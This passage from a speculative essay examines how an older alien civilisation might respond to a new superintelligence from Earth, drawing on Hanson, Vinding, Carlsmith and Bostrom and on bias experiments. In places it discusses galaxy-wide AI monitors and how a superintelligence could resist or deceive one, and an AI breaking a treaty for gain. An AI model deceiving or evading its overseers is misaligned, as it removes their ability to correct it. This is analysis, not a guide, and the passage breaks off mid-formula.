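Stone's view has also changed. By 2026 he expected defence to be stronger than attack in space, which weakens the case against replicators and superintelligence as such. He thought self-replicating spacecraft might be easy to stop, unless someone released them into uninhabited space and they had time to grow. He still worried about vacuum decay, faster-than-light travel and ideas so harmful that they could topple any civilisation that learned them.

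Stone suggests that triggering vacuum decay might take at least the energy of a star. A superintelligence running in a few data centres has far less than that, so a galactic police force worried about vacuum decay could let it exist and act only when it began to gather energy on that scale. Harmful ideas would be much harder to police, since discovering one might take only thought.

### Adding up small risks

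Stone argues that a galaxy-wide catastrophe is nearly certain in the end, however careful each civilisation is. Let N be the number of settled star systems, p the chance that any one of them starts a catastrophe in a given century, and T the number of centuries. If every system runs the same separate risk in every century, the chance that somebody starts one is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

Suppose, for illustration, that the Milky Way has 10^11 settled systems, roughly one for every star, and that each has a one in 10^12 chance per century of producing a dangerous superintelligence. The chance that at least one does so is then about 10% in a century, 63% over ten centuries and more than 99.99% over a hundred. Reducing the risk to 1% a century would require every system to be ten times safer.

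Spreading out does help at first. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the post, imagined planets that each have a 10% chance per century of destroying themselves and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone. As long as one planet survives, it can resettle the rest. The risk of extinction each century is 10% with one planet and about 1% with two. It is lowest with about six planets, at around seven in a million. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk reaches 63%.

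The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, but they aren't entirely, because whether anyone can trigger vacuum decay depends on physics, which is the same at every star. If there is a 50% chance that nobody can, the risk over ten centuries in the example is about 32%, and it never rises above 50% however long the galaxy stays settled. In 2026 Stone's estimate of the chance that such catastrophes are real, and could destroy a galactic civilisation, varied from day to day between 20% and 70%. That would cap the long-run risk somewhere in the same range, which is still terrible but well short of certain.

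Decisions can also be linked. If the same AI governed every system, it would probably make the same choice everywhere, so there would be roughly one chance of a bad decision instead of 100 billion, but that decision would affect every system. Ord points out that accidents are different, because 100 billion well-meaning systems can still have 100 billion separate accidents.

The calculation also assumes that the risk never falls. If it starts at about 10% a century and civilisations halve it every century, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is only 18%. If they reduce it by a tenth each century, the chance is 63%, and if they reduce it by only a hundredth, catastrophe is practically certain. Ord's condition for surviving indefinitely is that the risk keeps shrinking by some constant fraction, which gets harder while the number of settled systems is growing.

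Even if all the assumptions held, the total would be a poor guide to how to treat one newcomer. In a galaxy with 10^11 settled systems, a new superintelligence a million times more dangerous than the average system would add only 0.0001 percentage points to a risk of 10% a century. Destroying it would barely reduce the risk unless someone also policed all the others. In a nearly empty galaxy, the newcomer matters far more. If the only older civilisation has made itself very safe, the new AI could account for almost all the remaining danger, particularly if it is likely to spread and turn one risky system into billions.

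### A monitor for the whole galaxy

Stone's remedy is a superintelligence, or a group of them, that watches the entire galaxy and prevents anyone from creating a dangerous rival. Because of light delay, each would have to act alone while following a common plan. He gives six requirements for such a system:

- It must spread ahead of civilisation, or at least alongside it.
- Nobody must be able to overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
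- It must know every route to a galaxy-wide catastrophe or to astronomical suffering.
- It must be able to observe any activity that leads along those routes.
- It must have the power to stop anyone from starting either.
- It must be able to identify new alien civilisations and either become part of them or work with them.

As Stone says, something that knows all the dangers, sees everyone who approaches them and can always intervene is more or less God. He wrote his list of requirements for humans planning their own expansion, but the one about new alien civilisations also describes what an older civilisation might do to Earth. That civilisation would want its monitor in place before people built a superintelligence, because afterwards the monitor might have to force its way in.

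Some commenters on the post found the problem less daunting. Buck, for example, expected people to send AI monitors with their settlers to enforce the law. That could work for a civilisation's own colonies, where the monitor is present from the start. But a newly discovered civilisation has not agreed to the law, and its superintelligence may be able to resist or deceive a monitor that arrives late.

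The monitors could also start a catastrophe themselves. A galaxy with one at each star would contain 100 billion machines, each powerful enough to stop anyone. If each had even a one in 10^12 chance per century of starting a catastrophe, together they would recreate the 10% risk in the example. Giving them all the same design would make independent failures less likely but could leave the same flaw in every machine. Stone admits that the scheme sounds authoritarian and fears that it could lock a galaxy into terrible suffering. He considers leaving a way for someone to trigger a catastrophe if the system failed to prevent such suffering, but anyone who seized control of that mechanism could use it too.

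In 2026 Stone looked for responses less drastic than destroying a new superintelligence. He traced the danger to actors that are powerful enough to start a catastrophe, divergent enough to go their own way, and abundant enough that one of them will eventually start one. Removing any of these features would reduce the risk, so each suggests something an observer could do.

The observer could limit the new superintelligence's power by forbidding it to control more energy than some threshold, perhaps one star's worth. Whoever controlled the most energy could enforce the limit. But somebody would have to know the threshold, several small actors could pool their resources, and a limit on energy would not stop a harmful idea. Jacob Watts, whom Stone quotes, proposes a gentler addition, a monitor with little power of its own. It would look only for preparations for a catastrophe, delete everything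 else it saw, and alert others if it found any.

The observer could try to reduce divergence by giving the AI goals or rules that others already share. This would be unnecessary if advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions anyway. The observer could also confine the AI to its home system, or persuade it to grow inside virtual worlds that cannot affect anything outside, to keep dangerous actors from becoming common.

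Stone notes that aliens make it harder to keep the number of actors low, since no civilisation can control how many others arise. A cautious civilisation that stays at home leaves others to manage the galaxy. It may therefore feel pressure to spread quickly. Once it has spread, it can control others even if it no longer wants to protect them.

### Keeping control

A civilisation might also restrain newcomers to preserve its own rule. The economist Robin Hanson explains in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* how such a policy could grow out of ordinary politics. Human societies have come to govern on ever larger scales, and many people want stronger global rules on economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Hanson expects a fairly strong world government within a few centuries. By then artificial life may be evolving quickly, which would worsen the problems that the government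 exists to manage.

Independent colonies would threaten all of this. They could let their populations grow rapidly, adopt new values or outcompete industries at home. Light-speed communication delays would make them hard to govern, and one colony that breaks free and keeps expanding can cancel out success everywhere else. The simplest policy is to ban interstellar colonisation.

Hanson calls civilisations that expand aggressively and visibly "grabby". A civilisation that has banned its own expansion would be at a great disadvantage if it met a grabby one, so it has a reason to impose the ban on its neighbours too. Hanson suggests that if aliens are behind some UFO reports, the obvious reason for them to be here is to enforce the ban on humans. He regards alien involvement in UFO reports as much less certain than the existence of grabby aliens. His argument about governments does not depend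 on it, since he expects humans to face the same conflict over their own colonies.

One reader objected that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea, the country with the strictest limits on leaving, and asked what sort of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. Enforcing the ban abroad is even harder. A government that cannot trust its colonists would have to trust distant guards with powerful weapons, and guards that rebelled could become the expansionists they were meant to stop. Machines with fixed goals might be more reliable than colonists, so a ruler with dependable AI could find the ban practical. For the same reason, the ruler might fear an AI it had not designed.

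In *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures*, Magnus Vinding imagines a civilisation that expands without announcing itself. These quiet expansionists send probes to many stars and leave most of what they find alone. They let life arise and study the civilisations that develop, but step in before any becomes a rival.

The argument depends on technology having limits. If physics limits how good computers, engines and materials can be, an old civilisation's technology eventually stops improving. A younger civilisation that reaches the same limits has roughly equal technology, even if it started a million years later. Vinding estimates that at current rates of growth humans could reach the limits of information processing within about 250 years. A superintelligence might reach them much sooner, so an older power would see the arrival of one as a sign that a younger civilisation was about to catch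 up.

However, a civilisation that controls a million star systems can overwhelm a newcomer that controls only one, even if their technology is equally good. Vinding accepts that civilisations that have reached the limits of technology could still differ greatly in how much space they hold. An older civilisation could therefore let a superintelligence develop as far as physics allows, so long as it stayed in its home system. Vinding's argument supports confining the AI at least as well as it supports halting its development.

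Vinding estimates a chance of perhaps 1% to 10% that something from Earth will one day watch other worlds in this way, and argues that something is more likely than that to be watching Earth. If one civilisation sends probes to 1,000 worlds at about humanity's stage, 1,000 of the 1,001 civilisations involved are being watched. That proportion is correct for such a galaxy but doesn't show that ours is one, and we have evidence of only one technological civilisation, our own.

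### Why a watcher would wait

The civilisations that Hanson and Vinding describe would both probably wait a long time before interfering. Hanson's has banned expansion, so a society that stays in its own star system breaks no rule, and guards need only stop ships that try to leave. Vinding's would gain more from studying a young civilisation than from destroying it. The watchers could learn how intelligent beings develop, which could help them predict how a much stronger civilisation will behave when they eventually meet one. The most useful evidence comes late, when the young civilisation is close to the watchers' own level, so destroying it early would lose that evidence.

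Waiting another year before acting makes sense as long as what the watcher expects to learn is worth more than the chance of losing control that year multiplied by the loss. For example, if a year's observations are worth 1 and the loss from losing control is 1,000, the watcher should wait until the yearly risk reaches 0.1%. For nearly all of Earth's history the risk was zero, because no life on Earth could have threatened a visitor from another star.

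The aliens in Baum and colleagues' scenario strike early, which makes sense for an observer who must send a weapon across many light-years. An observer with machines already in the solar system has much less need to do so, because those machines can remain far stronger than the young civilisation until very late in its development.

An intelligence explosion could raise the yearly risk from far below 0.1% to far above it between one report home and the next. A watcher would therefore need to decide in advance what should trigger a response. It might choose the first attempt to launch self-replicating probes, which is a clear signal but perhaps a late one. It might instead choose the first AI able to redesign itself, which would leave more time but would also mean stopping many AIs that would never have launched probes.

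Probes sent to watch a civilisation could also enforce limits on it. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* reports on work by the physicist Gregory Matloff, who describes "benign lurkers" that observe Earth from a distance and "malignant lurkers", armed probes that assess it as a possible threat and destroy it. The same probe might be benign for a million years and then change its behaviour within a week, so people who found one could not tell from its past behaviour how it would respond to a superintelligence.

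Good conduct by the AI would help with some watching civilisations but not others. A police force that fears a catastrophe might accept an AI that kept its energy use low, allowed inspections and had limits it could not remove. A government that forbids expansion might accept one that did not expand. A ruler who wants no equals would have to stop even a kind and carefully designed superintelligence once its power approached the ruler's.

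Nobody appears to have interfered with Earth so far, but that is little evidence about any of these watchers, because all of them would have left Earth alone until now and we would see the same thing if the galaxy were empty. If a superintelligence from Earth sent self-replicating probes to other stars, each star where they copied themselves without interference would make it less likely that anyone nearby was enforcing a ban on expansion or guarding a monopoly on power.

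## Whether difference itself provokes hostility

A civilisation might turn on a new superintelligence simply because it was strange, whereas the attackers, police and rulers considered so far all respond to something a newcomer might do. Hanson thinks this motive explains much of the human fear of AI. If he is right, and if other minds share the tendency, even a harmless superintelligence could be in danger from observers with no good reason to fear it.

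### Separating danger from difference

An observer might discover two new superintelligences that are equally far away, have the same number of probes and have kept their promises equally well. One thinks and communicates much as the observer does, while the other is unlike anything the observer has met. An observer concerned only with danger will treat them alike. If it spares the familiar one and attacks the strange one, it is reacting to difference itself.

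The comparison isolates the effect of difference only if the observer also believes that the familiar AI and the strange one are equally cooperative. A strange mind is harder to predict, so an observer may reasonably think it riskier. To use invented figures, suppose the observer attacks whenever it sees more than a 15% chance of being attacked in future, and it puts that chance at 10% for the familiar AI and 20% for the strange one. It will attack only the strange one, and it would hold back if new evidence lowered the 20% to 10%. A prejudiced observer would attack despite that evidence. Economists call the first behaviour statistical discrimination and the second taste-based discrimination.

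Prejudice would also make the observer too trusting of its own kind, which would put it at risk. For example, it might spare a familiar AI that had a 20% chance of attacking.

The dark forest argument needs no prejudice at all, since two identical civilisations could suspect each other just as strongly.

### Hanson's charge of othering

Othering means treating a group with suspicion or hostility for being different rather than for what it does. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson describes it as an attempt to form a united front, in which members of a group refuse to trade, negotiate or share ideas with outsiders the way they do with each other, usually because they expect a conflict or see a chance to dominate. He thinks this is normally a mistake, since societies in recent centuries have usually gained more from trading with their enemies than from isolating or destroying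 them.

In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson draws on more than a dozen conversations he held with people who had thought about AI risk. He concludes that the best single explanation for their disagreements is how far each person "others" the AIs. Those who feel more partial to humans also tend to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive, similar to one another and good at organising a revolt. Hanson takes the fact that these beliefs go together as evidence that partiality drives them. This evidence is weak, because someone who had concluded on technical grounds that AIs would seek power would also expect deception and revolt. Hanson accepts that causation can run the other way too.

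In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson argues that evolution taught people to fear powerful strangers who live alongside them and might compete with them. He thinks this fear is misplaced with AIs, because they are our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean anything that shapes behaviour from one generation to the next, including culture. Developers are giving AIs human traits such as humour, friendship and respect for law, and he expects those AIs to pass the traits on to the AIs they help build. He compares stopping AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those at home, even though those people do not exist yet and would be Earth's own descendants.

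*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a cultural evolution blog, disputes that AIs are our descendants. People evolved to love their grandchildren because grandchildren carry their DNA, and an AI carries none. How people evolved doesn't determine whether an heir to human culture deserves the same loyalty, which is a question of values.

The argument from descent gives a distant civilisation no reason for tolerance, because an AI from Earth would not be its descendant. Hanson grants that once Earth people and space people both exist, it might make sense to support one's own side. An alien observer and a new superintelligence would already both exist, and each would be the kind of powerful stranger that people evolved to fear. Hanson's point about trade still applies, although light delay would make trade between stars very slow.

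Hanson also thinks that law and incentives do more than kindness to keep the peace. He points out that working adults could kill retired people and take their property, but they would face punishment and might become victims of the next such revolution. If so, people could live safely beside AIs that did not share their morals. But no court has authority over two star systems unless some civilisation polices the galaxy. A distant observer therefore has more reason than a person on Earth to care about a stranger's motives.

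### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge as two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They expect AIs to be more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
2. Neither expectation is correct.
3. Their extra fear of AIs is therefore an arbitrary preference for their own group.

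Carlsmith thinks the dispute depends on the second premise. Hanson supports it by arguing that the worriers underestimate both how much AIs will resemble us and how much future humans will differ from us. He expects AIs to resemble us because companies will design them for human roles and the law will restrain them. Human values have changed enormously in the past, mostly through competition and chance, and he expects them to keep changing even without AI.

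Carlsmith concedes that people have often mistaken a harmless difference for a dangerous one, and he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling the values of those who come after us. But he denies that the people most worried about AI object to machines as such. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent, would care about the welfare of a sentient AI and does not mind that it is made of silicon. Carlsmith adds that some differences justify fear. If Bob, unlike his neighbours, is willing to murder, they are right to keep power away from him.

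He thinks Hanson gives too little support for the claim that AIs will resemble us. An AI can do a human job well without sharing human values. The law protects people only while someone can enforce it, and Hanson does not show that anyone could enforce it if AIs held most of the military power.

Carlsmith argues that if Hanson is right about how human values will change, and our descendants would build a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection, then we have reason to worry about them too, and no less reason to worry about AIs. Hanson replies that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone would be glad of whatever process gave them their values, including beings devoted to maximising suffering. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks themselves would approve of the change after reflection. Aristotle might, if someone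 could persuade him that slavery was wrong. Hanson can't easily use that answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change.

Hanson and Carlsmith could agree that it is prejudice to fear an AI more than an equally powerful human who would behave in the same way. They disagree about how AIs will behave. Similarly, an outsider who saw an alien civilisation attack a superintelligence could not call the attack prejudiced without knowing how the attackers expected it to behave.

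### How hostility to outsiders could evolve

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models how people might have evolved to help their own group and attack others. In the model, altruists make sacrifices to help their group, parochial agents are hostile to other groups, and only agents with both traits fight. Neither trait does well alone, because altruists make the sacrifices while everyone shares the benefits, and parochial agents miss the gains from dealing with outsiders.

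*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* describes a simulation that starts with 20 groups of 26 agents, all tolerant and selfish. Each generation, every group meets another. The chance that a meeting is hostile is one minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares, and the chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war is the difference between their shares of fighters. For example, if half of one group and a fifth of the other are fighters and everyone else is tolerant, the meeting is hostile 60% of the time. War follows in 30% of the hostile cases, and the group with more fighters wins 65% of the wars and draws the rest. After a defeat, 75% of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' offspring replace them.

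The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states, a peaceful one full of tolerant, selfish agents and a warlike one full of fighters. In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate more than three times as high for early human societies, so the result does not depend on an implausible amount of killing.

The agents in this model have no appearance, language or customs. A difference matters to them only because it marks which side someone is on, so they do not respond to how different an outsider is. War is more likely when one side is much stronger, as an old civilisation would be when it first met a young superintelligence.

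*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now find the model's account of genetic evolution implausible because it relies on assumptions that later work heavily criticised. The paper's five studies, with 1,121 people, tested whether the model might still describe how attitudes change over a lifetime or a few generations. They measured parochialism by asking participants to divide money between a member of their own group and a member of another.

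In one study, 236 Americans considered pairs of groups such as Republicans and Democrats or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters. The same people were more parochial in the pairing where they saw the most conflict than in the one where they saw the least. The effect was small (0.14 standard deviations), but the original model cannot explain it because each of its agents has a single attitude to all outsiders. Another study compared Nyangatom people in Ethiopia who lived near hostile neighbours with others who lived several days' walk away. In the previous six months, 54% of the first group and 16% of the second had been involved in violence, yet the two groups were about equally parochial, perhaps because they saw the conflict as equally serious.

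Across the five studies, about half of the responses treated both groups equally, and most of the others favoured the participant's own group without trying to harm the other. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, call favouring one's own group "in-group love" and wanting to harm another "out-group hate". A civilisation with only in-group love might refuse to help a new superintelligence but would not want to destroy it. The two may not have evolved together. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions rival theories in which humans became cooperative because they raised children together or needed one another to find food.

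### How people treat machines

The closest human version of the test is a bargaining game. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, put 2,234 people into groups of three. In each round at least two players had to agree on how to split 12 points, and they could leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human.

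In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled as human. The players labelled as AI joined slightly fewer agreements, 83.5% compared with 88.2%, but 71% of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the agreements they did join. When players labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, their opening proposals gave an average of 3.3 points to the opponent labelled as human and 2.4 to the one labelled as AI.

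The label did not change a player's power or options, and the gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds. *A moral Turing test* suggests that the categories "human" and "AI" alone may trigger favouritism. But the experiment did not control what participants believed about AI players. They may have expected an AI to accept less, or thought that it had no use for money. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. Players also had no way to attack each other, so the game measured stinginess and exclusion but cannot show whether people would go further.

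*Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people treat AIs that disagree with them worse than humans who do. Its 500 participants guessed whether a screen had shown more or fewer dots than a given number. They then learned what another agent had guessed and allocated resources to it. Half the participants believed the agent was an AI, and half believed it was a person. Participants gave less to agents who had made a different guess, even though the disagreement was trivial, and they discriminated about equally against people and AIs. The estimated difference was 0.05 on a scale from −12 to 12.

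The contrast may exist because participants in the bargaining game were competing with the supposed AIs for money, while those in the dot experiment had nothing to gain or lose. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

People can also take a machine's side. Neuroscience News' *People Empathize with Bullied AI Bots* describes an experiment in which 244 people played a virtual ball game. When another human player left out an AI agent, participants threw it the ball more often, as people do for an excluded human.

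Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) studied fear more directly in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. In four experiments, 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy made AI seem more threatening. Sentience had no consistent effect on how threatening AI seemed, but it raised people's moral concern for AI more than autonomy did. Both traits make a machine more like a person, so if people feared machines for being different, autonomy should have reassured them. Their fear fits better with worry about what an independent machine might do. Autonomy's effect was very small, though. In the largest experiment, it explained about 0.3% of the variation in how harmful people thought AI was.

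Some people may still object to machines because they are machines. EASP's 2026 conference programme, *Social Psychology in the Age of AI*, includes a talk by Ladak and colleagues on measuring "substratism", their name for a moral bias against AI. Together, the experiments show that people readily favour their own side, but not that strangeness alone would make them want to destroy anyone.

### What a machine civilisation might inherit

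A machine could be biased against outsiders without any history of war, because it could learn the bias from its makers. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) gave 77 language models sentences to complete, some beginning with "We are" and others with "They are". The models favoured the in-group and disparaged the out-group much as people do. Tech Policy Press explains in *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias* that the bias can enter through the language in the models' training data. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents favour their own group even when very little distinguishes the groups.

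A machine civilisation might find such a bias easier to remove than people do. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Mirrors Human Bias*, filtering polarising material out of the training data reduced the bias in language models. But a civilisation that could edit its motives would still have to want this change. Its rulers might find hostility useful, or it might keep some suspicion of strangers because a society that trusted everyone would be easy to exploit.

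Rivalry between civilisations could select for hostility again. In Choi and Bowles's model, fighters spread because the winners' offspring fill the losers' territory, and self-replicating probes could spread around other stars in the same way. Ellery's error-correcting codes would keep one civilisation's probes from evolving into something more aggressive, but they would not stop an aggressive civilisation's probes from displacing a peaceful one's. Larger groups and more migration made fighters rarer in the model. A machine society could be enormous, which might reduce hostility, but light delay would limit movement between its parts.

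A civilisation that had never met another could not have evolved a response to aliens. It would probably treat its first foreign superintelligence according to habits formed among its own members, and those might be peaceful or warlike.

### Who counts as the stranger

People might seem stranger to an alien machine civilisation than the AI they built. Both machines could think very fast, copy themselves and survive for very long periods, none of which people can do. An observer that sorted minds by what they were made of might take the AI's side. If frightened people tried to shut down a superintelligence, the observer might even see this as an attack on one of its own kind.

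Hanson instead thinks our AIs will inherit so much from us that they will differ from alien AIs as much as we differ from the biological species that made those AIs. On that view, an alien machine would group humans and their AI together as foreign. The dot experiment suggests that a group can form around almost any difference, so counting the differences between two minds does not tell us which difference an observer will care about.

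An observer might also welcome the differences, either because it values diversity for its own sake or because it could learn from them. De Visscher imagines an AI whose makers sent it out to help their species survive, and which also wants to preserve itself and become more intelligent. Such an AI would probably see an unrelated biological species as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore or study it. But if two such AIs met, De Visscher expects that each would try to absorb the other's intelligence and they would merge. A newcomer with very different algorithms would have more to offer than one that thought in familiar ways. An old AI might even leave humanity alone in the hope that people would independently build something it could use.

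De Visscher calls these ideas speculative and gives little argument that merging would be better than the alternatives. The main difficulty is that two AIs can combine their knowledge more easily than their goals. They might agree to share resources in proportion to what each brought. If the older AI controlled a million star systems and the newcomer controlled one, the merged AI would devote about one system's worth of resources to the newcomer's goals, roughly what the newcomer had before. But the older AI would have little reason to offer even this if it could copy the newcomer's useful algorithms and discard the rest, which the newcomer would find hard to distinguish from being destroyed.

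The older AI would also be taking a risk, because it would have to run a stranger's software, which the proposed radio message from Earth would warn listeners never to do. Signals would take too long to travel between the two AIs for them to become a single mind, so they would exchange copies and keep thinking separately. De Visscher argues that a network of merged AIs would have no rogue members, but its distant parts would have to act on their own judgement for centuries at a time, and some might come to disagree.

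## The case for welcoming a new superintelligence

A new superintelligence might be good news for an older civilisation, because it could become a trading partner and bring order to an ungoverned region. Bostrom has made the fullest argument for this. His *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), a set of numbered notes on where morality comes from, introduced the idea of a cosmic host. In a 2024 draft, he went further and argued that the host may want people to build a superintelligence. The draft addresses people deciding what to build, but it also describes an observer who hopes for a newcomer, on certain conditions.

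### Why a host probably exists

Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists because one could exist in several unrelated ways. If space is infinite and roughly the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, however rare they are. String theory and some theories of cosmic inflation allow for a vast number of other universes. People may be living in a computer simulation, in which case at least one simulator exists. A god or a future superintelligence built by humans would also count as a host.

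Having several possibilities makes it more likely that at least one is real. If there were three independent possibilities, each with an illustrative 30% chance, the chance that at least one is real would be about 66%. Bostrom also mentions the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that people should treat their own existence as evidence that many observers exist. Anyone who accepts it should give more weight to a huge, crowded universe.

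The definition of the host is very wide. In *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, Cannon (2024) writes as a religious transhumanist, someone who hopes technology will carry people far beyond their present limits. He identifies the host with God and restates Bostrom's conclusions with only that word changed. They still make sense, so we can learn very little about the host's character from the definition. A god, a programmer and an alien AI might want quite different things from us, and we could show that one of them probably exists without knowing which.

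Many of these hosts could never respond to anything on Earth. Bostrom considers it far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains another civilisation. A host beyond it could prefer that distant civilisations build cooperative superintelligences but could not act on that preference, whereas a simulator, a god or a civilisation in our own galaxy could.

### How a host could influence places it does not control

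Even a host that could act everywhere might choose not to. A simulator could change anything in its simulation, but interfering might defeat the purpose of running it. Bostrom compares this restraint to that of parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but, out of respect for the child's autonomy, don't inject a serum that would guarantee it, even though they legally could.

A host's influence over a region can also grow if its members meet the inhabitants, if a simulator stops holding back, or if the inhabitants build a superintelligence that joins the host. Most of Bostrom's argument depends on this last possibility. In 2022 Bostrom imagined a worker who answers to a junior manager, who answers to a senior manager. The worker never deals with the senior manager directly, but still benefits from learning what the senior manager wants, because it affects how the junior manager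 behaves. A superintelligence on Earth could become a junior manager, with the people who built it as the workers.

### How norms could form

A newcomer can follow cosmic norms only if some exist. Bostrom allows for everything from a host whose members fight one another to one that acts as a single mind. Members might agree because advanced minds tend to arrive at the same values, though it is uncertain whether they do. They might also coordinate despite their differences, through contact, through influence, or by predicting one another's choices without contact.

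Civilisations in contact could develop norms much as people do, by dealing with one another and remembering who behaved well. Distance would make this slow, since two civilisations 1,000 light-years apart could exchange a message and a reply only 500 times in a million years. Each could see the other's borders more clearly than its interior, so a rule against crossing borders would be easier to enforce than a rule against mistreating the minds within them.

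A powerful civilisation could also influence regions it does not govern, as the United States and the Soviet Union influenced other countries during the Cold War without annexing them. It might, for example, offer protection and threaten to withdraw it. This makes sense if influence takes fewer resources than conquest and if others can rely on promises that take centuries to keep.

Civilisations that never meet might still coordinate if they reason alike. Suppose two of them face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. For illustration, say each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Let p be the chance that they choose alike. A civilisation that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's will expect 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1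 − p) from betraying. Cooperating is better when p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

Two copies of the same AI might easily exceed that threshold, but civilisations with unrelated histories might not. Many decision theorists also reject the reasoning, because one party's choice does not cause the other's. Bostrom also suggests a simpler motive. A civilisation might dislike the thought of others disapproving of it, and others can disapprove of a kind of act without seeing every instance.

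Rules between unequal parties may only look like norms. With a real norm, several parties expect one another to comply, and each helps to sustain it through restraint or enforcement. If a rule holds only because one party can easily force it on everyone else, that party is dominating the others, as Vinding's quiet expansionists would dominate their neighbours.

The distinction affects what a newcomer owes. Bostrom argues that people can have moral as well as self-interested reasons to respect cosmic norms. His examples are a traveller whose companions in a sleeping compartment want the window open, a guest who follows the rules of the house, and an immigrant who obeys mildly harmful laws. All three have entered a place that others share or own. A civilisation that receives orders from a stronger neighbour has not done so. It may be wise to obey, but these examples don't show that it has a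 duty to.

In 2022 Bostrom himself raised a similar worry, that the weak may be in danger if the powerful largely set the norms. He answered that norms protecting the weak can still arise, for instance when one elite faction makes a deal with the wider population to defeat another. He also thinks cosmic cooperation is worth some effort even if it has only a small chance of working, and he counts this as a good reason to save a bumblebee that strays into the house. But a newcomer that behaves this way can only hope that stronger strangers reason as it does.

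### Why the host may want us to build one

Suppose a host with norms cares about what happens in our region. It has little influence here now, because people mostly don't know what the norms require, have little motive to follow them, and are nearly powerless beyond one planet. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could work out the norms better than people can and better understand any reasons for following them. It would also have the technology to act on them across a much larger region. He concludes that the host may want us to build a superintelligence, provided it expects our region to have more value with one than without one.

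The host would welcome an AI aligned with it in almost any circumstances. Such an AI would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist, and it could judge this more reliably than its makers could. The harm is therefore limited, because the host could get back something close to a region with no superintelligence. Bostrom notes that shutting down is not quite the same as never having existed. The AI might already have dismantled a planet or launched probes that carry on without it.

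That limit applies only to an AI that already wants what the host wants. An AI with different goals could be a valuable trading partner and help to uphold the cosmic order, provided it is at least a decent citizen. If it is antagonistic or "quarrelsome", the host may wish that nobody had built it.

The stronger the host, the less sure it needs to be that a newcomer will cooperate before welcoming it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cooperative newcomer brings the host a gain of 10 and a quarrelsome one brings a loss of 100. The host should then welcome a newcomer only if it is at least 91% likely to be cooperative. If the host can contain a quarrelsome newcomer and lose only 5, a one-in-three chance of cooperation is enough. Welcoming a newcomer therefore suits a host with little to fear, while a more vulnerable one with the same information could reasonably refuse.

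Bostrom expects that a good cosmic citizen may use part of its resources for its own purposes and have some say in the norms, though it can't decide how much its own vote counts. The host might allot votes by person, civilisation, available energy or seniority, and Bostrom thinks we should not insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us. A newcomer might also be useful as an outside arbiter. Two members at war may both want a strong one to end the fighting, although a clumsy one could make things worse.

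In 2022 Bostrom guessed that cosmic norms would require newcomers to avoid harming things the host probably cares about, cooperate where everyone can gain, and be modest. He suggested that newcomers should also secure resources and later place them under the control of those norms. But to observers, an AI that claimed nearby stars in order to share them could look for thousands of years just like one that meant to keep them, and a civilisation that polices expansion might shoot down its probes.

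### Why easily satisfied goals matter

Bostrom thinks an AI's willingness to cooperate plausibly matters more to the host than what its goals are. That willingness may depend partly on how much the AI needs. People would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies, because one galaxy is enough for nearly everything they want. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would be indifferent, since on average it would get one galaxy either way.

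An AI's goals affect whether it will break an agreement when it could gain by doing so. Suppose a treaty gives an AI one galaxy, and a war would give it a 2% chance of 100 galaxies and a 98% chance of nothing. The paperclip AI would start the war, which yields two galaxies on average, but an AI with easily satisfied goals would keep the treaty because one galaxy is enough for it.

Such goals could also make trade possible at distances that rule out contact. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, proposed giving an AI the extra wish that many distant AIs each make a particular object, which he calls a cookie. A cookie could be a one-megabyte data file. The AI can't make cookies in places it can't reach, but a distant AI could make one with almost no effort, and would do so if it expected the new AI to use some of its resources as the distant AI wished.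 The two would never exchange a message, so each would have to predict what the other would do. This arrangement is known as acausal trade.

Bostrom illustrates this with an AI that has two goals. Let M be how well it achieves its main goal, such as making paperclips, and let C be the share of independently created alien AIs that make a cookie. Leaving out a tiny extra term, the AI tries to maximise

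M × (1 + 0.1 × C)

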